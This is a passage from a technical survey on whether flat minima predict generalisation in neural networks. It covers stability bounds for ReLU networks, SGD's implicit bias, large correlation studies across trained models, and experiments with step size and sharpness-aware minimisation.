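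The left side of the inequality depends on the function and the data but not on how the weights are scaled, so rescaling them can't make a rough function flat.

The inequality also explains why gradient descent resists memorising noise. Suppose m evenly spaced examples have labels with noise of standard deviation σ. A function that passes through all of them has slopes of order σm between neighbours, and the slope changes at almost every example. These changes add up to order σm², so λmax must grow in proportion to m². With ten times as many examples, gradient descent needs a step size a hundred times smaller to converge to such a fit.

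Qiao and colleagues show that, away from the edges of the data, a stable solution approaches the true function with a mean squared error of order m^(−4/5). This is essentially the best possible rate for functions with a limited total change of slope, and kernel methods can't do better than m^(−2/3). However, Qiao and colleagues assume that gradient descent reaches a training loss at least as low as the true function's, which they check only in experiments. The result also depends on training with the squared error. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) proves that, with the logistic loss, overfitting solutions can be arbitrarily flat if the weights grow without limit, much like the overconfident one-weight classifier of the previous section.

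### Many inputs, and the shape of the data

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the limit on roughness to networks with many inputs, where it is much less useful. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. It proves that, with m training examples, the worst generalisation gap among stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(2d+2)), but no faster than m^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions with small weights, the rate is about m^(−1/4) in any dimension. Halving m^(−1/4) takes 16 times as many examples, but halving m^(−2/(d+1)) with d = 100 takes more than 10¹⁵ times as many.

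Flatness again constrains the network least near the edge of the data. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface, where a plane can cut off a small cap in exponentially many directions. A hidden unit that is active only in one cap affects few examples, so it can have large weights without adding much curvature. Liang and colleagues call the result "neural shattering".

They saw this in a network with 2,048 hidden units trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, λmax hovered around the stability limit of 2.2, and each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The squared error against the true function was 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

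Small weights and low sharpness, which nearly coincide in matrix recovery, therefore need not occur together. Matveev, Fojtík and colleagues find that the two conflict when training runs at the stability limit, and that the best performance requires a balance between them (described in the Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence's *Paper Deep Dive*, 2026).

Real images don't fill a ball evenly. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove that if the inputs lie in a few balls of lower dimension s, the gap shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(2s+4)). The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. At the other extreme, inputs on the surface of a sphere offer no protection. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, a network can fit them exactly with

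λmax ≤ 1 + 3/m

This holds for any labels, including random ones. With 1,000 examples, λmax is at most 1.003, so even a step size of 1.99 does not rule out memorisation. The corners of Wen and colleagues' cube also lie on a sphere, and their memorising network likewise uses one unit per example. Removing the biases from the hidden units helps here too, and restores a rate of about m^(−1/4) for inputs spread evenly over the sphere.

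Liang, Cloninger and colleagues compared the two kinds of data in 50 dimensions, again with a noise variance of 1. The trained network's error against the true function was 1.02 on inputs from a sphere and 0.07 on inputs from 20 lines, where many hidden units were active on 10% to 40% of the examples. They also labelled 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs with the same rule. Gradient descent soon fitted the noise in the Gaussian data, but did not readily fit it in the MNIST data for tens of thousands of steps.

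The geometry of the data is therefore a plausible reason why flatness is more useful on images than the ball result suggests. The bound is still weak. For s = 10 it shrinks as m^(−1/24), so halving it takes about 17 million times as many examples. The theory also covers only two-layer networks.

### SGD can prefer a sharp solution

Stability limits rule out some minima but don't determine which of the others training will choose. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solve this problem for deep linear networks that learn a linear map from noisy labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. At a small step size, it approximately minimises

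L(w) + (η/4) · average of ‖batch gradient‖²

All global minima have the same training loss, so SGD moves towards those where the batch gradients fluctuate least. These are also the flattest minima only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction.

Take a two-layer network that has to copy two independent inputs of unit variance to two outputs. The smallest possible trace is 8, and Xu and colleagues' formula gives the trace that SGD selects:

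| Standard deviations of the noise on the two outputs | Trace selected by SGD |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 19 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 146 |

The second layer's weights multiply the noise on an output before it enters the first layer's gradient. Large second-layer weights therefore add little fluctuation on a quiet output. They also allow small first-layer weights, which reduce the fluctuation of the second layer's gradient. In the last row, the two weights leading to the quiet output are about 0.12 and 8.4, close to the supposedly artificial solution (10, 0.1) of the previous section. The trace varies eighteenfold across the table, but the test error stays the same because all the networks compute the same function.

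Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in ordinary nonlinear networks, including transformers, where more uneven label noise led to a larger trace. Switching to gradients on the full training set stopped the sharpening. The formula describes where SGD ends up in the limit of small steps, but not how long that takes, so a practical training run may stop well before reaching that point.

In this model, all the minima that SGD selects share the same Hessian spectrum. Weight decay can have a similar effect without any gradient noise. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, fit a number t by a product of D weights, minimising

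(t − w₁w₂⋯w_D)² + (α/D) Σ wᵢ²

Except at two borderline values of t, all global minima have the same product and the same spectrum. The penalty forces the weights to have equal magnitudes, so the minima differ only in their signs, which don't affect the eigenvalues. With two weights, t = 1 and α = 0.1, the weights are both 0.97 or both −0.97. At both minima, the Hessian of the penalised loss has eigenvalues 3.8 and 0.2. No function of the spectrum can rank these minima, but they make the same predictions, so no ranking is needed.

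Kamber and Parhi prove that for almost every matrix target, all global minima have the same product and the same norm in each layer. This gives a lower bound on the trace, but they establish a constant spectrum only when the target is a single number.

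## Correlation studies across many trained networks

In simple models, whether flat solutions generalise depends on the architecture, the data and the measure of flatness. No theorem settles the question for networks used in practice, so researchers rank many trained networks by sharpness and compare the ranking with test error or the generalisation gap. Early studies of small image classifiers supported sharpness as a predictor of generalisation, but most later studies, which used larger and more varied networks, did not.

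### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks in two ways with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. One version computed each gradient on 256 examples and the other on 10% of the training set. They repeated every run from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest training loss in a small box around the solution, in which each weight wᵢ can move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1):

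sharpness = 100 · (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

For small ε, this measure is closely related to λmax. These are the averages for ε = 0.001:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 29 / 707 |
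| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 13 / 422 |

In all six cases, large batches led to a sharper minimum and lower test accuracy, although training accuracy was above 98% either way. A sharpness of 205 means that the loss can rise from almost zero to about 2 within the tiny box, close to the 2.3 of a classifier guessing among ten digits. The loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

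The difference in sharpness is a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. On MNIST, the large-batch network was 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one but only 0.2 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the deep network trained on large batches was 33 times as sharp as its small-batch counterpart and 5.3 points less accurate. When architectures differ, the sharper network can even be the more accurate one. The deep CIFAR-10 network trained on large batches was 32 times as sharp as the shallow one trained on small batches, yet it was seven points more accurate.

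Large batches also mean fewer weight updates for each pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and colleagues found in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that the accuracy gap came from the smaller number of updates and disappeared when they adjusted that number. Goyal and colleagues, according to the same survey, trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and built up to it gradually at the start of training. Large batches therefore don't have to generalise worse. Keskar and colleagues tried other remedies, including data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and adversarial training. These narrowed the accuracy gap, but the networks still ended in relatively sharp minima, which suggests that accuracy can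 recover without flatness recovering to match.

### Seven settings and 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues warned that when an experiment varies only the batch size, the batch size may cause both the sharpness and the loss of accuracy. They therefore varied seven settings at once: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values per setting, 3⁷ = 2,187 in all. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks, on which they tested over 40 measures. Before measuring sharpness, they merged each batch normalisation layer into the preceding convolution to remove the freedom to rescale the convolution's weights. They also left out data augmentation, because augmented networks often could not reach the common training loss. Since these networks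 also tend to generalise better, any measure that reflected the training loss could have appeared to predict generalisation just by separating augmented networks from the rest.

The best measure was a form of worst-case sharpness that scales perturbations to the size of the weights. For each network, they found the largest perturbation at which the training error stays below about 10%, and took its inverse. Kendall's τ with the generalisation gap was 0.484 over all networks, and the granulated coefficient, which compares only networks that differ in one setting, was 0.516. The number of weights scored −0.154 on the granulated coefficient, and a bound based on the largest singular value of each layer scored −0.434. The gap itself, blurred by random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points, scored 0.487. (Over all networks, the blurred gap scored 0.714, far above any sharpness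 measure.)

These results made sharpness look like the most promising predictor. But Jiang and colleagues also report how well each setting alone predicts the gap. These predictions follow the usual rules of thumb that larger learning rates, smaller batches, more dropout, more weight decay, and deeper and wider networks all reduce the gap.

| Setting that differs | τ for the best sharpness measure | τ for the setting itself |
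|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Sharpness ranks networks that differ only in learning rate about as well as the learning rate itself does. A score that added up the seven rules of thumb would have a granulated coefficient of 0.59, the average of the right-hand column. This is higher than that of the best sharpness measure, and computing the score would not require the trained weights. The comparison slightly favours the rules, since they summarise years of experience of what improves test accuracy. Even so, sharpness clearly adds information only for the optimiser and, to a lesser extent, for width.

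They also tested how much a measure reveals once some of the settings are known. For every choice of up to two settings, they computed the share of uncertainty the measure removes about which of two networks has the larger gap, and they kept the smallest share. The same sharpness measure again did best, with 0.054, about as much as a predictor that orders 64% of pairs correctly would remove. Without this control, its τ of 0.484 means that it orders 74% of pairs correctly, so part of its success comes from the settings.

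### Averages can hide complete failures

A measure with an average τ of 0.5 might order 75% of pairs correctly whichever setting changes. Another measure with the same average might order every pair correctly for three quarters of the setting changes and every pair wrongly for the rest. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a measure should be judged by its worst case, because a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest prediction.

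Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset. They defined an "environment" as a pair of configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of two layers versus three. They trained each configuration from ten random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. For each of 24 measures, many derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, they computed how often it wrongly predicted which network in a pair had the larger generalisation gap, giving more weight to pairs whose gaps differed more. Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong for all pairs.

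This test is severe because a measure fails if it does badly in even one of thousands of environments. The results for single settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Norm-based measures did best on changes in learning rate, and a few measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds did well on some changes in depth. One of these, a flatness measure that accounts for weight size, worked when depth changed from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

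Random variation between runs is a further problem, because changing the width barely affected the generalisation gap. Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments had differences larger than the noise, and Jiang and colleagues did not filter out differences smaller than the noise. In the environments that vary depth on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than a coin flip on average, whereas sharpness had scored 0.82 for depth in Jiang and colleagues' study. The two studies covered different ranges of settings, and most of the earlier networks used dropout, while none of the later ones did. A correlation can therefore depend heavily on which networks a study includes, even when the datasets are the same.

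Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about measures computed on trained networks in general. They report that switching to another variant of SGD, or slightly changing the learning rate, can reverse a measure's trend as the training set grows, even when performance stays almost the same. One PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such changes but did not reflect differences in the complexity of the data at all.

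### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

These early studies used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on transformers and larger datasets, mostly using models that other groups had trained. They compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples without augmentation, so that all models in a comparison shared one loss surface. For their main measure, they searched for the highest loss on batches of 256 examples while letting each weight move by at most a fraction ρ of its magnitude. They computed this measure with and without the logit normalisation that corrects for overconfident predictions.

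They looked for evidence of either of two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness and test error are highly correlated. The weak one is only that the flattest models generalise well, which would still allow some sharp models to do so. These are the values of τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error:

| Models | Test data | With logit normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
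| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet-A (shifted) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 50 BERT models | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50 BERT models | HANS, word overlap (shifted) | −0.09 | −0.24 |

If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ among 50 models would still fall outside ±0.2 about one time in 20, so the values near zero are indistinguishable from chance.

The 56 vision transformers were trained from scratch on ImageNet with different settings for augmentation, weight decay, dropout and final learning rate. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, a wide enough range to test whether sharpness predicts error. With logit normalisation, the models formed two clusters by sharpness, depending on whether they were trained with dropout and a related technique, but the clusters did not differ consistently in test error. Without logit normalisation, the flattest models tended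 to have the highest error.

Average-case sharpness with logit normalisation did better. Its τ on ImageNet was 0.42 to 0.46, depending on the radius, so models with lower values tended to have lower error. This correlation did not hold among 54 similar transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, where τ was between −0.11 and −0.25. The pretrained models also generalised better than the original 56, yet had higher worst-case sharpness.

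The 72 CLIP models were the original CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and 71 versions fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Worst-case sharpness was a poor predictor of their error on ordinary ImageNet images. On shifted test sets, such as artistic renditions, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs, the flatter models mostly did worse. This contradicts a common intuition that flat minima should be especially robust to changes in the data.

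The 50 BERT models are the cleanest case because they are copies of one language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and differ only in their random seed. They did almost equally well on the standard MNLI test, so a low correlation there means little. On HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on superficial cues, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% in the word-overlap category. With ρ = 0.0005, worst-case sharpness had no correlation above 0.04 on MNLI or any of the three HANS categories. The correlation (τ) for average-case sharpness was as low as −0.58 in the word-overlap category, so sharper models often did better.

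Most of these results concern test error. Large models often don't fit their training data completely, so ranking them by generalisation gap could have given a different order. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the ImageNet and CLIP comparisons using the gap and found only small changes.

### Different training recipes on CIFAR-10

The large models differ from the earlier ones in that they are transformers, have larger datasets, and are further from a minimum of the training loss. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness partly measures the gradient. To separate these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. They varied the learning rate across a hundredfold range and also varied the strength of SAM. About half of the networks trained with augmentation, and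 about half with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

Among ResNets trained with the same choice of augmentation and mixup, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all ResNets, τ was only 0.30 with logit normalisation and −0.36 without it. Pooling groups can easily weaken or reverse a correlation that holds within each group. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 6%, 7% and 8%, while three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 3%, 4% and 5%. Within each group, τ is 1. Across all six networks, the sharper network has the higher error in only six of the 15 pairs, so τ is −0.2.

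Sharpness was a worse predictor for the transformers. Without logit normalisation, τ was −0.68, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error. Correlations were weak even within most training recipes. Small datasets and low training error therefore don't restore the relationship between sharpness and generalisation for transformers.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 definitions of sharpness at four radii each, and none correlated positively with test error for both transformers and ResNets. For the transformers, all 48 values of τ between sharpness and CIFAR-10 test error were negative. For the ResNets, they ranged from −0.53 to 0.30, and the sign could depend on the radius. For worst-case adaptive sharpness without normalisation, τ rose from −0.36 at ρ = 0.001 to 0.26 at ρ = 0.008. With normalisation, it fell from 0.30 to −0.04. A researcher who chose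 the definition and radius after seeing the test errors could therefore report either a positive or a negative correlation for the same ResNets.

### The learning rate as a common cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that sharpness mostly reflects training settings, above all the learning rate. The mechanism is clear for λmax, since gradient descent on the full training set tends to keep it near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Adaptive sharpness has no such formula, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments it too was lower at higher learning rates, especially among networks trained with the same recipe.

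The correlation between sharpness and test error can change sign between settings, even when a high learning rate produces flatter networks in both. When a ResNet is trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation, and flatter networks then have lower test error. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a high learning rate overwrites features learned from a far larger dataset, so the flatter models cope less well with shifted data.

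The small transformers fit this account. Without augmentation, all of them converged, the learning rate had no visible effect on test error, and sharpness did not predict it. With augmentation, higher learning rates reduced test error, and several definitions of sharpness correlated with it. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that higher learning rates lower λmax at every batch size but improve test accuracy only when batches are small.

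The account also suggests that the earlier experiments may have been less varied than they seemed. When a high learning rate helps, it does so largely by adding noise to the gradient steps. Batch size and momentum change the same noise, as does weight decay in networks with normalisation layers. A study that varies all four may therefore be mostly repeating one test of sharpness rather than running four independent tests.

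All 50 BERT models used the same learning rate, so it can't be why the sharper ones did better on HANS. Sharpness could also correlate with learning rate and still contain further information about generalisation. One could test this by comparing many networks with the same learning rate, batch size and training recipe but clearly different test errors.

Sharpness can predict generalisation without causing it, as the two-weight network in an earlier section showed. It could therefore help someone choose among ResNets trained with one recipe, even if making a given network flatter did not lower its test error. But a correlation found under one recipe is no reason to expect the same ranking to work after a change of optimiser, augmentation or architecture. A consistently negative correlation, such as the one among the small transformers, refutes the claim that flatter networks generalise better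 in every setting, though flatness might still help when everything else is equal.

### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly found the same dependence on the setting. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, trained ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. They tested the trace and several other measures, including SAM's sharpness measure and its adaptive version, for which they tried 13 radii between 10⁻⁶ and 1. Their own measure, covered in a later section, correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than any of these.

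*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Across 24 detectors of fake speech, sharper ones generally had higher error rates, though the strength of the correlation varied between test sets. Some detectors were trained with Adam and others with SAM, which produced flatter and more accurate detectors. The choice of training method could therefore explain much of the correlation, and a separate correlation for each method would be more informative.

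Cheng and colleagues question whether a single number should rank the networks. They use a measure of sharpness alongside a measure of complexity, such as the length of the weight vector, and predict that one network will generalise better than another only when it is lower on both. Their score is the share of these predictions that are wrong. With suitable measures, the method did well across many architectures, optimisers and datasets, including mixed collections of models. However, the score excludes every pair of networks in which one is flatter and the other simpler, which is where a user would most need guidance.

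The study's best complexity measure was the overall size of the network's logits on a reference dataset. This measure may work partly because the study used the generalisation gap in loss, which overconfidence can raise without affecting accuracy. Testing the measure against classification error would show how much of the result depends on overconfidence.

The radius of the perturbation mattered more than the choice between trace and λmax. Cheng and colleagues computed both measures from the Hessian, adjusting for the size of each weight, and also estimated them by moving the weights a finite distance and recording the change in loss. Larger perturbations often predicted the gap much better, and the Hessian itself sometimes failed as a predictor. Its eigenvalues are purely local, so they can't supply whatever information the larger perturbations add. Choosing a large radius is not always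 safe, however, since in the ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues τ rose with the radius for one version of sharpness and fell for another. Cheng and colleagues also found settings that even their best pairs explained poorly, and they leave open whether better measurements would be enough or whether other factors are missing.

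## Experiments that change curvature and watch test accuracy

A correlation between sharpness and test error may come from the learning rate or some other setting that affects both. An experimenter can guard against this by holding the data, architecture and initial weights fixed, deliberately changing the curvature, and measuring test accuracy. This still doesn't isolate curvature, because test accuracy depends only on the function a network computes. An intervention that changes accuracy must also change that function, and the new function will differ from the old one in more than curvature. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the curvature without changing its function, but then accuracy stays the same.

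The most informative experiments lower curvature in several different ways. If test accuracy rises every time, curvature is a plausible cause. If it rises with only some methods, something else must be involved.

### Setting λmax with the step size

In gradient descent on the full training set, an experimenter can control λmax almost directly by choosing the step size η, because λmax tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with infinitely small steps, λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

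At practical step sizes, λmax reaches 2/η well before it would otherwise peak. The weights then oscillate along the top eigenvector, which makes the training loss jump and then recover. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. In one run, they trained with a step size of 2/200 until λmax levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. λmax immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises this limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9.

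Step size controls λmax only imperfectly. Under cross-entropy, λmax usually drops at the end of training as the predictions become confident. With small batches, it doesn't settle at a fixed value, although larger steps still lower it.

### Lower λmax without better accuracy

Kaur and colleagues used this control to test whether lowering λmax improves generalisation. In their main experiments, they trained VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. They compared batches of 100 and 5,000 images and used the same initial weights for every setting.

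| Change to training | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batch | lower | higher |
| Higher learning rate, large batch | lower | no better |
| Higher learning rate and batch size together | lower | about the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batch | lower | higher |
| Stronger SAM, large batch | lower | slightly lower |
| Dropout rate well above 0.2 | lower | lower |
| Batch normalisation, at high learning rates | similar | higher |

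With small batches, higher learning rates and stronger SAM lowered λmax and improved test accuracy, as the flatness conjecture predicts. With large batches, λmax fell just as reliably, staying close to 2/η, but accuracy levelled off. At intermediate batch sizes, the benefit of a high learning rate faded gradually. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with about the same λmax, which counts against the explanation that flatness only helps below some threshold that the large-batch networks never reached.

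Raising the learning rate and batch size together suggests what else might matter. Let B be the batch size and C the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Each step of SGD adds noise with covariance η²C/B. Over a stretch of training in which the step sizes add up to T, there are T/η steps, so the total is

TηC/B

The noise therefore stays the same if η and B grow in proportion. Kaur and colleagues kept B/η at 20,000, for example, by pairing a learning rate of 0.005 with a batch size of 100 and a rate of 0.025 with a batch size of 500. The networks reached similar test accuracy, but λmax was lower at the higher rate. Accuracy depended on the amount of noise, while λmax depended on the learning rate. They found the same in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation.

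The other two comparisons are weaker evidence. The dropout experiment used a different network, with two hidden layers, on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Both λmax and accuracy were lower at a dropout rate of 0.7 than at 0.1. But the higher rate switches off 70% of the hidden units at every step, and the damage could easily outweigh any benefit of flatness. Comparing networks with and without batch normalisation is also risky, because normalisation makes λmax depend on the length of the weights. Still, at low learning rates with small batches, the normalised networks had both a lower λmax and a lower accuracy, the reverse of what the conjecture predicts.

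The main results also do not fully extend to networks with batch normalisation, where higher learning rates and SAM both improved accuracy even for large batches, though the SAM result comes from a single run. Kaur and colleagues add that their findings may not hold for other measures, such as the trace. Their experiments do show that lowering λmax is not sufficient to improve generalisation.

### Sharper networks that generalise better

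Good generalisation does not require a low λmax either. Granziol found that weight decay raised both accuracy and sharpness in every architecture he tried, including the logistic regression and wide residual network described earlier. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, it raised held-out accuracy on MNIST from 94.4% to 96.7%, while training accuracy barely changed. The Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, validation accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.4% and the Frobenius norm increased about sixtyfold.

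*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) proposes that weight decay helps by reducing the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its input. A ResNet-18 trained without weight decay had almost no sharpness but a relatively large Jacobian norm and generalisation gap. For every form of regularisation in the study, the Jacobian norm correlated with generalisation more consistently than sharpness did. On this account, flatness helps only when it comes with a smaller Jacobian norm, as it does in the two-weight network when the weights are balanced.

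Changing the optimiser can also raise curvature while improving generalisation. Granziol trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with Gadam, which combines the adaptive optimiser Adam with weight decay and averages the weights over the last part of training. The network generalised better than the same one trained with SGD, although its λmax was almost 40 times as large. Because the network used batch normalisation, shrinking the weight norm by a factor of about 6.3 would be enough to produce this difference without changing the function. *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* (2020) also reports that the largest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm can be strongly misleading when comparing adaptive with non-adaptive optimisers.

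Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, tested how the optimiser affects the link between flatness and generalisation. They trained many networks with two hidden layers of 40 units to tell low digits from high ones, using 500 MNIST images, or cars from cats, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. To obtain networks that fitted these images perfectly but generalised to different degrees, they added varying numbers of mislabelled images to the training set. Under SGD, flatter networks tended to generalise better, with a lot of scatter. Under Adam this relationship broke down, although the networks generalised about as well as before. It also broke down on MNIST under Entropy-SGD, which explicitly seeks flat regions. The breakdown was weaker in a ResNet-50, so the results from these small networks may exaggerate it.

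Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the layers of a trained network, which made it much sharper without changing its function, and then resumed SGD. The sharpness soon fell back, and the network settled on nearly the same function as before. This supports the view that ordinary training avoids such artificially sharp points.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

The best evidence for flatness comes from SAM. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a bound that holds with high probability under some technical conditions:

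population loss ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. They replace h with ordinary weight decay and try to minimise the rest. Finding the worst δ exactly would be too expensive, so they approximate the loss as linear within the radius ρ. The worst perturbation then points along the gradient g, and each update is

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

The method computes one gradient to find the perturbed weights and a second at those weights, then uses the second to update the original weights. Each step therefore takes about twice as much computation as a step of SGD.

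Expanding the second gradient shows what SAM actually penalises:

∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖) ≈ g + ρHg/‖g‖

The right-hand side is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖, so to first order SAM penalises the length of the gradient. As Kaur and colleagues point out, this differs from penalising λmax. It can still lower λmax by making sharp minima unstable. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the extra term multiplies the step by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, so the weights start to oscillate more and more widely when

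ηλ(1 + ρλ/‖g‖) > 2

When η and ρ are both 0.05 and the gradient has length 1, the highest stable λ is 20, compared with 40 for ordinary gradient descent.

SAM improved accuracy in almost every test that Foret and colleagues ran. These are some of the test errors:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
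| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

On CIFAR, SGD was allowed twice as many passes through the data as SAM, so SAM's extra computation does not explain its gains. SAM helped most when labels were wrong. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomised, test accuracy was 26.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. SAM also reached much flatter minima. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, λmax was about 24 after SGD and 1.0 after SAM.

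Two results fit poorly with the idea that SAM helps by lowering worst-case sharpness. The update above omits some second-order terms of the true gradient, and including them made the results worse in an initial experiment, even though it should minimise the intended objective more accurately. The bound also calls for a single worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, yet test error fell as m, the number of examples used to compute each perturbation, became smaller. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), perturbations computed from 128 examples substantially improved generalisation, while random perturbations and perturbations computed from the full training set did not. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' finding that SAM stops helping un-normalised networks when batches are large.

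### Why small groups of examples matter

A simplified version of SAM suggests why m matters. Let the perturbation be ρ times the gradient gₘ of a group of m examples, without dividing by its length. On average, the update then approximately minimises

L + (ρ/2) · [‖g‖² + tr(C)/m]

At a minimum, the gradient g is zero, so only the tr(C) term remains, and it vanishes as the group size m grows. Small groups therefore penalise the variance of the gradient between examples. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) derives effects of gradient noise for three unnormalised variants of SAM and concludes that the noise regularises sharpness and that this effect correlates closely with generalisation.

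This could reconcile the flatness conjecture with Kaur and colleagues' experiments. In a well-calibrated classifier C is close to H, so SAM with small m penalises something close to the trace of H, which they did not measure. However, tr(C) also measures how much the gradients differ between training examples, and reducing those differences might be what helps. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) removes the full gradient from the perturbation, leaving only the noise, and reports better generalisation than with standard SAM. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Deep Neural Network Generalization Using m-Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, split each batch into several parts with separate perturbations and obtained networks that were both flatter and more accurate than with SAM. Either the lower curvature or more similar gradients could explain their result.

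Other explanations don't rely on curvature:

- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, prove for two-layer convolutional ReLU networks and a particular kind of data that SAM prevents the network from fitting noise early in training. The loss in their problem is not smooth, so they consider arguments based on the Hessian insufficient.
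- *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) finds that SAM's predictions can vary less than those of gradient descent when labels are noisy. SAM's solutions also tended to be flatter in the settings it studied.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) attributes the gains on new tasks and shifted data to better representations of features that are hard to learn.
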